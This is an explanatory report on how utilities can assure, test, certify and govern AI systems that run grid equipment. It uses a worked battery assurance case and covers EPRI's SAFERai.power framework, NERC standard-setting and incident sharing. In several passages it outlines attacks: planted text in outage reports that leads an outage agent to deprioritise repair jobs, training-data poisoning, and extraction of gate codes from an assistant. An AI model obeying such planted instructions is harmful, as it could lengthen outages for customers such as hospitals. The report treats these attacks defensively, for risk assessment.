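In Europe, the AI4REALNET project tests AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its evaluation plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project's work up to September 2025. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures. In the grid tests, they alter the data the AI receives but leave the simulated grid unchanged. Researchers then measure how far performance falls and how well it recovers. The plan also covers operators' workload and trust.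 The summary gives no scores for any system under attack.

The project's grid software, AINETUS, is now open source (Enlit World, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*). It includes AI agents, an operator's screen and a grid simulator called Grid2Op, according to AI4REALNET (2026), so a utility can run its own attacks on the software without waiting for the project to publish scores. The utility would first have to model its own network, because results from another test grid show little about which of its lines would overload.

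## What evidence justifies trusting an AI system, and for how long?

After testing an AI system, a utility has to decide whether the results justify putting it into service. The managers who decide, and the regulators who may later question the decision, usually did not run the tests. An assurance case helps them judge the results by setting out a claim about how the system will behave in a particular use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects the two.

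*AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships and energy equipment, uses an autonomous ship as an example. The claim is that the ship can navigate safely in fog. The argument is that its vision model handles poor visibility and its navigation system remains robust in the same conditions. Evidence for each part could include simulations, test results and monitoring logs. Writing the argument down lets a reader look for what it leaves out, such as a worn camera.

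### A short case for a battery

Suppose a utility has a 20-megawatt battery that stores 40 megawatt-hours (MWh), next to a transformer that can carry 50 megawatts. An AI model forecasts demand and prices, then sends the battery commands to charge or discharge. The utility wants to keep 10 MWh in reserve, enough for 30 minutes at full power if a line fails. A fixed rule outside the AI rechecks the current command every few seconds.

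The claim is that, from April to September, the model can run this battery without overloading the transformer or using up the reserve. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rule blocks any command that would break either limit | Engineers ran it on every combination of demand, charge and command, in small steps |
| The rule receives accurate readings | Two meters measure the transformer's load, and the battery maker's software reports the charge |
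| If the AI stops, the battery returns to a conventional schedule | Engineers cut the connection repeatedly on test hardware |
| Operators can take over | Staff completed unannounced drills on every shift |

The argument is that if the rule works and has accurate readings, a bad decision by the model can lose money but can't break either limit. The case is designed not to depend on how often the model is wrong. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Confidence may have to come from the design of the system around the component.

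The weakest step is the claim about accurate readings. No instrument measures a battery's charge directly, so the maker's software estimates it from current, voltage and temperature. The model and the rule both use that estimate. If it is 4 MWh too high, the rule will stop the battery at an apparent 10 MWh when only 6 remain, enough for 18 minutes instead of 30. The only evidence against such an error is the maker's accuracy figure, which applies to a new battery.

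The utility could strengthen this step by fully discharging the battery every few months and measuring the energy with an independent meter. Until it has done so, it could keep 14 MWh in reserve, which would cover an error of that size.

### What goes in the file

The evidence for an assurance case could go in an AI System Risk File, which EPRI's *SAFERai.power* proposes as a minimum set of evidence for each important use of AI. EPRI is still developing the template, so the entries below only illustrate what the battery's file could contain.

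| Field | Possible entry for the battery | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Scheduling one battery, with no control of other equipment | Both |
| Data provenance | Three years of metered demand, market prices and a named weather service | Both |
| Capabilities and limitations | Average forecast error of 3%, untested above 38°C | Supplier |
| Autonomy and oversight | Acts alone within the rule's limits, and any operator on shift can stop it | Utility |
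| Test results | The supplier's simulations and the utility's trial alongside operators | Both |
| Deployment conditions | Load readings no more than 10 seconds old, normal network layout | Supplier sets them, utility confirms them |
| Monitoring | Weekly forecast error and number of blocked commands | Utility |
| Incidents | A meter that froze for an hour in May, and what staff did | Both |
| Reassessment triggers | New model version, new permissions or changed layout | Both |

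EPRI plans to keep the supplier's evidence separate from the utility's because a product can be appropriate in principle but unsafe in a particular utility's environment. The supplier can describe the product's version, purpose, limitations and validation, but only the utility knows which permissions it granted, how it connected the product and whether it trained its staff.

Suppose the supplier tested the battery model with load readings that were at most 10 seconds old. The utility connects both the model and the fixed rule to a database that updates every 15 minutes. At 5 p.m. the transformer carries 30 megawatts of customer demand, so the model charges the battery at 18 megawatts, which brings the total load to 2 megawatts below the transformer's limit. Demand then rises by 4 megawatts in ten minutes. The transformer now carries 52 megawatts, and neither the model nor the rule can detect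 the overload until the next update.

The supplier's test report is still accurate, and the utility's record of the connection may be too. Only comparing the two would reveal the problem. If the utility files a single report under "testing", it can easily mistake the supplier's good results for a check that nobody made.

DNV (2023) recommends a similar division, in which each company assures its own part and the overall case covers how the parts depend on each other. In the battery example, the age of the readings is one such dependency, so the utility needs to name someone responsible for checking it.

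### What a bill of materials can show

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, much like the ingredients on a food packet. CISA and its partner agencies advise utilities to request one from equipment suppliers and to ask where the supplier hosts any AI models. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, proposed 50 elements for AI systems, in seven groups:

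| Group | Examples of what it lists |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the bill of materials, when, and with what tool |
| System | Components, data flows, outside services, intended application |
| Models | Version, producer, training method, known limitations, fingerprint of the model file |
| Datasets | Origin, collection method, sensitivity, statistical properties |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software, link to a list of hardware |
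| Security | Controls, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Robustness measures, uptime, response time |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one of the model's parameters gives a different code, so a utility can check that the model it is about to load is the one it tested. When someone discovers a flaw in a code library, the utility can use the list of components to find every system that uses that library.

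None of this shows how the model will behave. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the supplier calculated the fingerprint, the fingerprint will match a poisoned model. The dataset entries can list the source of past demand records but can't prove that nobody altered them there. The performance figures come from whoever measured them, usually under different conditions from the utility's. The proposal also has no separate element for the instructions that a utility gives a language model, although changing them can completely change the model's answers.

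For a hosted model, the proposal allows "unknown" as the fingerprint if whoever writes the bill of materials can't access the model file. The bill of materials therefore helps utilities least with models that can change without their knowledge. The working group also considered an element for the system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. Without it, a compromised model that only gives advice and one that controls a battery could have almost identical entries.

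The G7 elements are voluntary, and the working group states that a bill of materials is not enough by itself. It also has to be connected to tools that track vulnerabilities.

### Why approval expires

DNV's conventional certificates normally last three to five years, but the company warned in 2023 that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI-enabled system. The warning applies best to models that keep learning from live data. The battery model has fixed parameters, but its approval can still go out of date as the conditions around it change.

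The nuclear regulators distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the training data no longer represents the data the model receives, for instance during a summer hotter than any on record. In model drift, the relationship the model learned is no longer true. If thousands of households buy electric cars, electricity demand will be different for the same weather and time of day.

Other changes happen on a particular day, so the utility can plan its response to them:

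| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Crews connect more customers to the transformer | Forecasts and load calculations | Simulation with the new layout |
| The battery ages, or its maker updates the software | The charge estimate | The full discharge test |
| The AI's account gains control of a second battery | The limit on how much harm an error can do | Consequence rating and red-teaming |
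| The supplier releases a new model version | Forecast accuracy | Recorded-data tests and a trial alongside operators |

An assurance case records which evidence supports which claim. A new model version doesn't change the fixed rule, so engineers can reuse the evidence that the rule works. Without the assurance case, they would have to repeat every test or guess which ones to skip.

During a storm, operators may reconfigure the network several times in an hour, too quickly for a retest after each change. The approval should therefore list the network layouts that the tests covered, and the battery should switch to its conventional schedule in any other layout.

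### A rule for detecting drift

For a maintenance model, CISA suggests statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags values outside normal variation. The utility could apply it to the battery model's forecasts. Suppose the daily forecast error averaged 3.0% during the trial, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The utility would then raise an alarm if the average error for a week exceeded 3.4%.

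If each day's error is independent, the standard deviation of a weekly average is

0.5 / √7 ≈ 0.19 percentage points

The threshold is then about 2.1 standard deviations above normal. If errors are normally distributed, the average would exceed it by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, or 0.9 times a year.

Each alarm moves the battery to its conventional schedule for two days while an engineer investigates. If this loses $1,500 a day and the engineer's time costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $4,000, and the rule costs about $3,600 a year. Rules that check each day separately compare as follows:

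| Rule | False alarms a year | Yearly cost | Average time to notice a lasting rise to 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any day above 4.0% | 8.3 | $33,200 | 6 days |
| Any day above 4.5% | 0.5 | $2,000 | 44 days |
| Weekly average above 3.4% | 0.9 | $3,600 | About 10 days |

The weekly rule is the best compromise, but its real false-alarm rate would probably be higher, because a heatwave can make forecasts worse for several days in a row. The utility should also keep comparing errors with those in the original trial. If it recalculates "normal" from recent weeks, a slow decline in accuracy will raise the threshold along with the error.

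Kortmann and Cramer's factory experiment showed that forecast error can't be the only measure. The utility should also count the commands the rule blocks and compare the battery's earnings with what it would have earned under the conventional schedule.

A drift alarm usually leaves time to plan the switch to the conventional schedule, but some events should trigger the switch immediately. For the battery, these could include load readings more than 10 seconds old, disagreement between the two meters, or a model file whose fingerprint doesn't match.

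### Responding to a compromised model

Suppose the fixed rule blocks 30 commands in one evening, when it normally blocks one a week. Staff can't tell at first whether the cause is an attack, a broken meter or a faulty update. The battery must keep working, so they can't simply unplug it as they could an infected office computer.

1. Operators move the battery to its conventional schedule and suspend the AI's account.
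2. Security staff copy the model file, its inputs and its logs before anyone reinstalls anything.
3. Engineers feed the same inputs to a clean copy of the approved model. If it gives the same bad commands, they should suspect the inputs or the original training. If it doesn't, someone may have replaced the model.
4. Staff close the route the attacker used and change any passwords the AI's software could read.
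5. The utility restores a version from before the compromise, repeats the relevant tests and runs it alongside operators before giving it control again.

The hardest part of the recovery is deciding which version of the model is clean. CISA advises utilities to maintain a known good state they can restore from a backup. But if the training data was poisoned, the last backup may contain the same flaw, and retraining on the same records would reproduce it. The utility has to find out when the tampering began, perhaps by comparing the records with billing data, and retrain on data it can verify. The nuclear regulators warn that retraining can itself introduce new biases, so the retrained model needs testing like any new model.

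If the supplier hosts the model, the utility can't restore it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available and to preserve logs after an incident. CISA also recommends that suppliers tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, even if there is no conventional security flaw. The conventional schedule may have to run for weeks while the supplier investigates, so operators should test it for more than a few hours.

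### Lessons from nuclear power and certification

Nuclear operators have long experience of writing safety cases but little of using AI in them. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a project in which regulators and companies examined two uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and it notes that few nuclear installations anywhere use AI in operation.

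ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until staff understand the risks better. For the battery, this could mean a larger reserve during its first summer. In their joint paper, the three regulators argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, so a simpler, independent system should limit the harm. The battery's fixed rule follows this advice, but it isn't fully independent because it relies on the maker's charge estimate.

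The nuclear regulators also give an example of how an AI system that seems unimportant to safety can affect it indirectly. If the system recommends less maintenance on a turbine and the turbine then fails more often, the reactor has to shut down more often, which puts extra demand on its protection systems. Adelard, a safety consultancy that wrote two research reports for ONR, recommends assessing the whole system, including people, data and organisation, because analysing the algorithm alone would miss such effects.

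DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, applies to many industries. Its users define what the system must achieve, plan how to support each claim, gather evidence and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They repeat these steps as the system changes. The method helps organise evidence, but a utility still has to decide what results are good enough. DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits when companies decide they need them.

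Certification under IEC 62443, the international series of security standards for industrial control systems, gives a buyer evidence from someone other than the supplier. A certifier can check that a controller authenticates its users and verifies updates, or that its maker follows a secure development process. The certificate doesn't show that an AI model inside the product makes good decisions.

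AI also affects how buyers should use the standard's four security levels. Level 2 is meant to resist intentional attacks by people with general skills and simple tools, and level 3 is meant to resist attackers with skills specific to industrial systems. The Monterrey intrusion showed that AI can supply some of those specific skills, so a utility that chose level 2 because few attackers understand its equipment should reconsider.

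Certifying the AI itself is harder. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that apply to operational technology (OT), and that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

### When the file becomes paperwork

Critics of assurance cases object that people write them to get approval and then stop thinking about the risks. This happened with the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people involved had treated it as a formality because they assumed the aircraft was safe.

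DNV accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that a case written late and updated by hand often stops matching the system. It proposes connecting the case to the software that trains and monitors the model, so that each new release updates the evidence. This would keep the forecast results current but would not reveal a risk that the argument had missed. The battery maker's accuracy figure could stay in the file for years, with no update required, while the battery aged.

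A better protection is to let people outside the project check the evidence. They need the raw results, including failed runs, and the fingerprint of the exact model that produced them. The file should also state in advance which finding would lead to approval being withdrawn. An outsider can then rerun a random sample of the recorded decisions. If 5% of the records were wrong, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record.

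An outsider has to check both that the utility's test records are genuine and that it ran the right tests. With a hosted language model, the first check may be impossible unless the supplier keeps the version that was tested. Because the model's answers vary, the outsider would have to compare failure rates over many runs instead of single answers.

Much of the evidence would also help an attacker, so a utility can't publish all of it. A regulator or independent laboratory could inspect it all in confidence. ONR plans to separate advice from approval, with an independent team making any future decisions about AI systems in the nuclear sector. A utility could do the same by having someone who didn't choose the battery model, and whose budget doesn't depend on it, decide whether to renew its approval.

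## How do industry working groups write a shared framework?

The utility in the battery example set its own limits and decided what evidence was enough. If every utility did this alone, a supplier would have to answer a different questionnaire for each customer, and regulators would struggle to compare the results. Companies therefore write frameworks together, through research institutes, standards bodies and trade groups. For AI in the power sector, the main attempt is SAFERai.power, which EPRI announced on 6 August 2026.

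### SAFERai.power

The project grew out of the Open Power AI Consortium, which EPRI launched in March 2025 with partners including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI developer Articul8, as Utility Dive reported. The consortium exists mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. According to EPRI's *Work Groups*, one group is developing an AI model specialised in power systems, another collects promising uses, and a third passes on lessons from companies that have deployed AI. Bolo AI (2026), a software company that had just joined, reported that the consortium had more than 250 members by June 2026, over half of them technology providers. SAFERai.power adds a common way to judge whether an AI system is ready for use.

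EPRI (2026) named 28 founding members of SAFERai.power. Twenty are utilities or other power companies, two (MISO and PJM) run regional grids, five sell technology, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, and the last is NERC. EPRI counts regulators among the members, but no government regulator is on the list. The president of NARUC, the national association of state commissions, only gave a supportive quotation. GE Vernova, Hitachi and Schneider Electric, which make grid equipment and control software, are listed as members on the page for EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium* but are not founders of SAFERai.power. Their absence is a significant gap because utilities will buy much of their AI inside such products.

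Founders commit for two years. EPRI charges large organisations $40,000 a year, medium ones $25,000 and small ones $15,000, and says that all members have equal access to the work. It also expects about 80 hours of expert time from each member. If that is the total for the project, the 28 founders will supply 2,240 hours, a little more than one person's working year. So EPRI's staff will probably do most of the writing, while members comment and run pilots.

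| Phase | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Structure of the risk file, risk classes, guidance on autonomy |
| Months 7–12 | Test protocols, a prototype register of AI systems, pilot evaluations |
| Months 13–18 | Version 1.0, templates for safety and reliability cases |
| 2028 | Full open-source toolkit, transfer to a long-term steward |

If August 2026 was the first month, version 1.0 will appear between August 2027 and January 2028. EPRI does not appear to have announced any results since the launch.

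EPRI plans to map the framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation), IEC 62443, concepts from the CIP standards and the EU AI Act. Mapping saves work because one record can serve several purposes. For example, both a CIP auditor and an engineer applying IEC 62443 can use a list of an AI agent's permissions. Mapping doesn't guarantee compliance with any of them, since each has requirements that a shared record may not cover.

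### How much security it covers

SAFER stands for safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability. It covers security through the mapping to IEC 62443 and CIP, and through questions about system access, write authority, suppliers' updates and incident response. Security has no letter or deliverable of its own. Answering those questions would show that the outage agent described earlier could edit every repair order in a district.

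EPRI's public plan does not mention attackers. Its tests include benchmarking, fallback behaviour and monitoring for drift, but not red-teaming or prompt injection. A supplier could fill in the test section with good results on ordinary outage reports even if its agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the text it reads.

EPRI's toolkit may have the same weakness. It will include a language model that helps collect evidence, some of it from documents that suppliers wrote. Text planted in one of these documents could influence the draft assessment. EPRI leaves consequential decisions to human reviewers, which limits the harm if the reviewers read the original documents.

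EPRI has not published its risk scenarios, which may well include attacks, and it has a separate white paper on the cybersecurity risks of AI in energy. The founders could close most of the gap by requiring test results from attackers who adapted to the defences of any system that has write access or reads text from outside the company.

### Other groups doing similar work

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after public workshops and drafts. The framework is voluntary and sorts the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST also writes profiles that adapt it to a technology or setting, such as the 2024 profile for generative AI. A profile for critical infrastructure has to suit hospitals and waterworks as well as power grids, so the power sector has to supply details such as how old a meter reading may be before a battery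 controller should stop using it.

A committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) writes the IEC 62443 standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose member countries vote on drafts. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries' votes support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. The process usually takes years, but buyers can then require the standard in contracts, and certifiers in many countries can test against it.

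The Internet Security Alliance, a trade group, wants companies to write governance patterns once and reuse them across industries. Its energy paper also proposes extending CyTRICS, a voluntary programme in which government experts test industrial equipment, to cover AI. Board members discussed shared or government-supported services for medium-sized utilities that can't afford continuous AI-assisted testing. Utilities can't yet apply any of these proposals.

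In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to divide the responsibilities with a voluntary framework that listed what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government should each do. The department wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of several AI companies. In January 2025, about two months after the framework came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the board. The department also ended the memberships of its advisory committees, which removed the people best placed to update the framework.

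### From vocabulary to upkeep

A group has to agree on its terms before it can set limits. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) demonstrated a model that labels points on a local network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. It labelled 84% of 45 points correctly but missed 5 of the 21 at risk, and 2 of its 18 alarms were false. A slide calls the share of alarms that were correct, 89%, the "false alarm rate", which most readers would take to mean the share that were false.

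"False alarm rate" commonly means either the share of normal points that a model flags or the share of its alarms that are false. The model wrongly flagged 2 of 24 normal points, or 8%, and 2 of its 18 alarms were false, or 11%. If a framework required a false alarm rate below 10%, the model would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

Next, the group writes scenarios. The power sector has done this before, through the National Electric Sector Cybersecurity Organization Resource (NESCOR), which EPRI led with Energy Department funding. NESCOR wrote more than 100 short accounts of how an attack or mistake could disrupt the grid. In one, an employee with legitimate access disconnects large numbers of customers through their smart meters. Each account also lists the weaknesses that make the event possible, its effects and possible safeguards. Utilities with quite different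 equipment could therefore discuss the same event.

As a shared description of risk, NESCOR's collection worked well. It was less successful as a safeguard, because nothing obliged a utility to act on it. The third version came out in December 2015, long before utilities had language models to worry about. An entry for the outage agent, in a similar format, might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Planted text in an outage report |
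|---|---|
| What happens | The agent lowers the priority of other repair jobs |
| What makes it possible | Its account can edit every order in the district |
| Effects | Longer outages, possibly at hospitals |
| Safeguards | Write access to one order at a time, a cap on changes per hour |
| Test | Testers plant text in reports to a copy of the agent and adapt it after each failure |
| Evidence | Model version, number of attempts, logs of every changed order |

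The test and evidence rows turn the description into something a utility can check. The group then decides which systems need which tests and asks for comments on the draft. NERC allowed 45 days for comments on a draft guideline about vendors' incident response, according to its *Standards, Compliance, and Enforcement Bulletin* (2025).

Pilots show whether people can use the draft. If two engineers assess the same agent and one rates it moderate while the other rates it high, the question behind that rating needs rewriting. A pilot should also record how long the assessment took, because a utility with no specialists won't use a framework that takes a specialist three weeks to apply.

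Competition law limits what members can discuss, because many of them are rivals. Dziho's presentation began with a warning to participants not to disclose sensitive business information and to avoid even the appearance of agreements that restrain trade. Members can agree on a test, but each should decide separately whether to buy from a supplier that fails it.

A shared framework needs an owner to maintain it, a budget for that work, and agreed events that trigger a revision, such as a serious incident or a new kind of attack. EPRI does not plan to arrange long-term stewardship until 2028. Given what happened to the Homeland Security framework, it seems better to arrange this earlier, while the founders are still funding the work.

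### From a guideline to a binding standard

In North America, a voluntary guideline can eventually lead to a mandatory standard through NERC. A technical group first identifies a risk. According to NERC's *Reliability and Security Technical Committee (RSTC) Work Plan Process*, the group explains how the risk affects the grid, what expertise the work needs and what kind of document would help. The committee then ranks the risk using criteria that include likelihood and impact. The result may be a white paper, a guideline or a formal request for a new standard. RTO Insider reported that NERC's board agreed to a major reorganisation of its committees at the end of 2025, so the groups involved may have changed.

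If NERC accepts the request, a team of industry experts drafts the standard and publishes it for comment. Companies then vote in ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. The standard needs a two-thirds weighted majority, then approval from NERC's board, then from FERC. FERC can order NERC to address a problem and can send a standard back, but it can't write one itself.

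| Subject | Starting point | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing loads | Task force, August 2024 | Passed the industry ballot, October 2026 | 26 months |
| Checking computer models of generators | White paper, March 2020 | Expected to finish in 2025 or later | Nearly 5 years or more |
| Virtualisation under the CIP standards | Revision began in 2016 | FERC approval, 2026 | About 10 years |

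The rules for large computing loads concern data centres' effect on the grid, so they are relevant here only as an example of how quickly a framework can develop. The task force's white paper in July 2025 led to an alert to industry that September (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC issued its final voluntary guideline in May 2026 (Spina, Ramadevanahalli and Goldfin, 2026, *What NERC Reliability Guideline Means For Large Loads*). Two months later, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by 31 December. The drafts passed their ballot in October but still need approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

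Early agreement on a problem doesn't guarantee a quick standard. In the work on generator models, NERC's technical committee endorsed the request within three months of the white paper, but Texas RE later listed the project as continuing until at least 2025.

FERC's deadline probably explains much of the difference. FERC has issued no such order for AI that utilities use themselves. If NERC set up a task force on this use of AI in January 2027 and kept to the pace of the large-load rules, it would file a standard with FERC in about May 2029. FERC would then have to approve the standard, and companies usually get more time after that to comply.

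NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) explains why the process is slow. Membership of the body that votes on standards fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and some companies say they can't keep up with the drafts. Rule changes in 2023 saved only a little time. Reformers had also proposed a shorter comment procedure for requests that technical committees had already endorsed, but stakeholders did not support it. After a compromise replaced it, more of these requests went through the longer procedure. In 2024 NERC's board twice used special powers to complete standards that the industry had failed to agree on. It had held these powers for more than a decade without using them.

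### Suppliers and their own tests

Suppliers who help write a framework have an interest in tests their products will pass. They also know things others don't, such as how a model was updated and which logs it can produce, so a group that excluded them could write tests that nobody can run.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group convened by the International Society of Automation. The participants came mostly from equipment and software companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, joined by staff from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing, which isn't an official ISA position, draws a "bright line" against generative AI acting alone in high-consequence control systems. A person, called the command broker, must make the final decision. Suppliers rarely propose limits on products they could sell.

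The line between generative AI and machine learning also leaves room for products they already sell. The briefing treats generative AI as unpredictable, but considers machine learning more acceptable in control systems because it can be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input. But a deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time. When researchers attacked the voltage controller in simulation, false readings made it break voltage limits even though it was not a language model. Predictability makes a system easier to test but does not make it safe, so the line should depend on what the system can do to equipment as well as on the type of AI.

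Utilities have a conflict of interest too, since an easier test gets their projects approved sooner. EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) lists executives from at least eight of the SAFERai.power founders, including the chair. This is normal for a member-funded institute, but it means few people involved have a duty to object on behalf of customers.

EPRI's promise that higher fees don't buy more influence addresses inequality between members, but not the interests they share. EPRI would do more about shared interests by letting suppliers propose test methods but not vote on pass marks, and by publishing the reasons for each pass mark. It could also pay a national laboratory to try to get a deliberately unsafe system through the tests. If that system passed, the tests would need to change, regardless of who wrote them.

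### Small utilities

For a small utility, the lowest fee is $30,000 over two years, and the 80 hours of work would add $8,000 if an expert's time costs $100 an hour. This may be affordable for a company with a technology department, but not for a town utility with a dozen employees. The American Public Power Association lists six publicly owned utilities among the founders, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the New York Power Authority. All six are large, so none can easily say what the framework would be like for a small organisation.

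Small utilities don't have to be members to use the toolkit, which EPRI plans to release as open source. EPRI says the templates should suit organisations without large AI programmes. Small utilities could also share a seat, if EPRI allowed it. Fifty of them splitting the lowest fee would pay $600 each over two years, and one engineer could represent them all.

Using the framework will probably take more work than writing it, because somebody has to complete a file for each important AI system. Suppliers could do much of this once for all their customers, because EPRI keeps suppliers' evidence separate from each utility's. A small utility would still have to describe its own permissions and connections, and the pilots should include at least one small utility to find out how long that takes.

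Members of the wider consortium can commit less time. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Benefits and Expectations* estimates about five hours a year for webcasts and 24 for workshops. Members could follow the discussion in that time but could hardly change the draft.

### Can a committee keep up with AI?

EPRI allows up to 18 months for version 1.0. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. A list of attacks written in the first phase would be badly out of date by the time it was published.

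Limits on an agent's permissions and fixed rules outside the AI would stay useful much longer than attack examples, pass marks or model-specific advice. EPRI plans a "stable question set" that adapts to each use. The working group could keep such questions in the main text and put the faster-changing material in an annex that a few experts can revise within weeks.

This arrangement is harder to keep if the framework becomes law. A mandatory standard that required utilities to follow the latest annex would let a private group change their legal duties without a vote or FERC's approval. Regulators could instead refer to one dated version, but that version would go out of date like the rest of the framework. A better option is to require each utility to test its AI against current attacks and justify its choice of tests. This keeps the details out of the standard but gives auditors something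 to check.

### Voluntary or mandatory?

Before 2007, North American utilities followed NERC's reliability policies voluntarily. The official inquiry into the August 2003 blackout found that several organisations had violated these policies, and recommended mandatory standards with penalties. Congress authorised such standards in 2005. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a failure at one company can black out customers of neighbouring companies, who had no say in its safeguards. The companies most likely to ignore a voluntary framework probably include those that need it most.

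The case for voluntary adoption is stronger while nobody knows which tests work. A mandatory test that measures the wrong thing would be hard to withdraw, and companies would spend money on passing it instead of on better protection. Voluntary frameworks can also cover the local distribution networks that fall outside the CIP standards. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state commission had issued formal guidance on utilities' operational AI by August 2026. Arizona had opened the only formal inquiry, with a workshop expected in October.

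Buyers and regulators can give a voluntary framework some force without a new standard. A utility can refuse to buy an AI product unless the supplier completes its part of the risk file. A state commission can ask to see the file before it lets the utility recover the system's cost from customers. Because NERC is one of the founders, its staff would already know what the pilots had found, which could speed up work on a later standard. They would have to avoid treating a framework they had helped write as proven.

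The duties that need no further research could become mandatory first. A utility can record which model version it runs and what each agent's account may change before anyone agrees on how to measure resistance to prompt injection. Tests and pass marks should stay voluntary until pilots have shown that different assessors reach the same result and that systems that pass cause fewer problems than those that fail. In the meantime, founding members could publish how many of their AI systems have a completed file, so that people outside the group can tell whether utilities are using the framework.

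## How can the sector share findings and check that a framework works?

A completed risk file shows that a utility used a framework, but not that the framework included the right questions. Failures give the best evidence of whether it did, but a single utility will see only a few. Utilities therefore need to tell each other what went wrong, so that working groups can use those accounts to test the framework.

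### What is worth sharing

Suppose a dispatcher rejects a batch of changes from the outage agent described earlier, then finds that someone had planted an instruction in a public report. Nobody lost power or broke into the network, so a US utility would probably have no duty to report it. But every other utility with the same agent would want to know that day. So would utilities whose agents use different models, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

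| Finding | What another utility could do with it | Why the first utility might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Incident: an agent reordered the repair queue | Search its own outage reports for the same text | Customers who waited longer might sue |
| Near miss: a fixed rule blocked 30 battery commands in one evening | Check whether it installed the same update | An auditor might ask what else went wrong |
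| Failed test: testers got gate codes out of an assistant | Repeat the test | The supplier's contract may forbid publishing results |
| Model weakness: a forecast is far too low above 38°C | Use another method on hot days | The supplier may treat the model's accuracy as a trade secret |

Utilities also have to protect details of the grid, such as a control centre's network diagram, but a useful report can often leave these out. Other utilities would need to know the planted text, the model version, what the agent's account could change and what stopped the change, but not the name of the district.

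Text that reliably defeats a widely used model is more dangerous to circulate. The utility could tell the supplier first, send other utilities a general description, and hold back the exact wording until there is a fix. Its contract could let it share test results with the supplier's other customers after, say, 30 days.

### Where a report can go

The main channel in North America is the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects threat reports from utilities and sends out warnings. Under CIP-008, owners of high- and medium-impact systems must report a successful intrusion to E-ISAC within an hour of identifying it. Reports about an agent on the office network would usually be voluntary. NERC runs E-ISAC and also enforces the CIP standards. It separates E-ISAC from its enforcement staff, but a cautious lawyer may still advise a utility to report as little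 as possible.

CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security in January 2025, after two exercises with about 150 specialists. Its checklist covers what happened, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected (Smith, 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). Sharing is voluntary, and participants mark each report to show how widely others may pass it on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, the playbook excludes AI safety concerns that involve risks to life, health, property or the environment.

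That exclusion leaves out some of the failures that matter most on a grid. In Konjicija and Peleš's experiment, two models cut costs by switching off spare generators, with no attacker involved. A utility that saw this in practice could report it to NERC, which publishes lessons from operating problems. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two in June, on a SCADA failover (a switch to a backup system) and on a loss of telecommunications caused by poor oversight of a contractor. A report on an AI tool's failure would suit the same series.

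The White House proposed a sharing centre for AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. A year later it launched Gold Eagle, which has a narrower scope. Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the companies that can fix them, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, lists utilities among Gold Eagle's users, although National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reports signs of an early focus on banks.

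A verified list of flaws would help a utility choose which to fix during a rare planned outage. But Gold Eagle can't order a supplier to fix anything. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration did not say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

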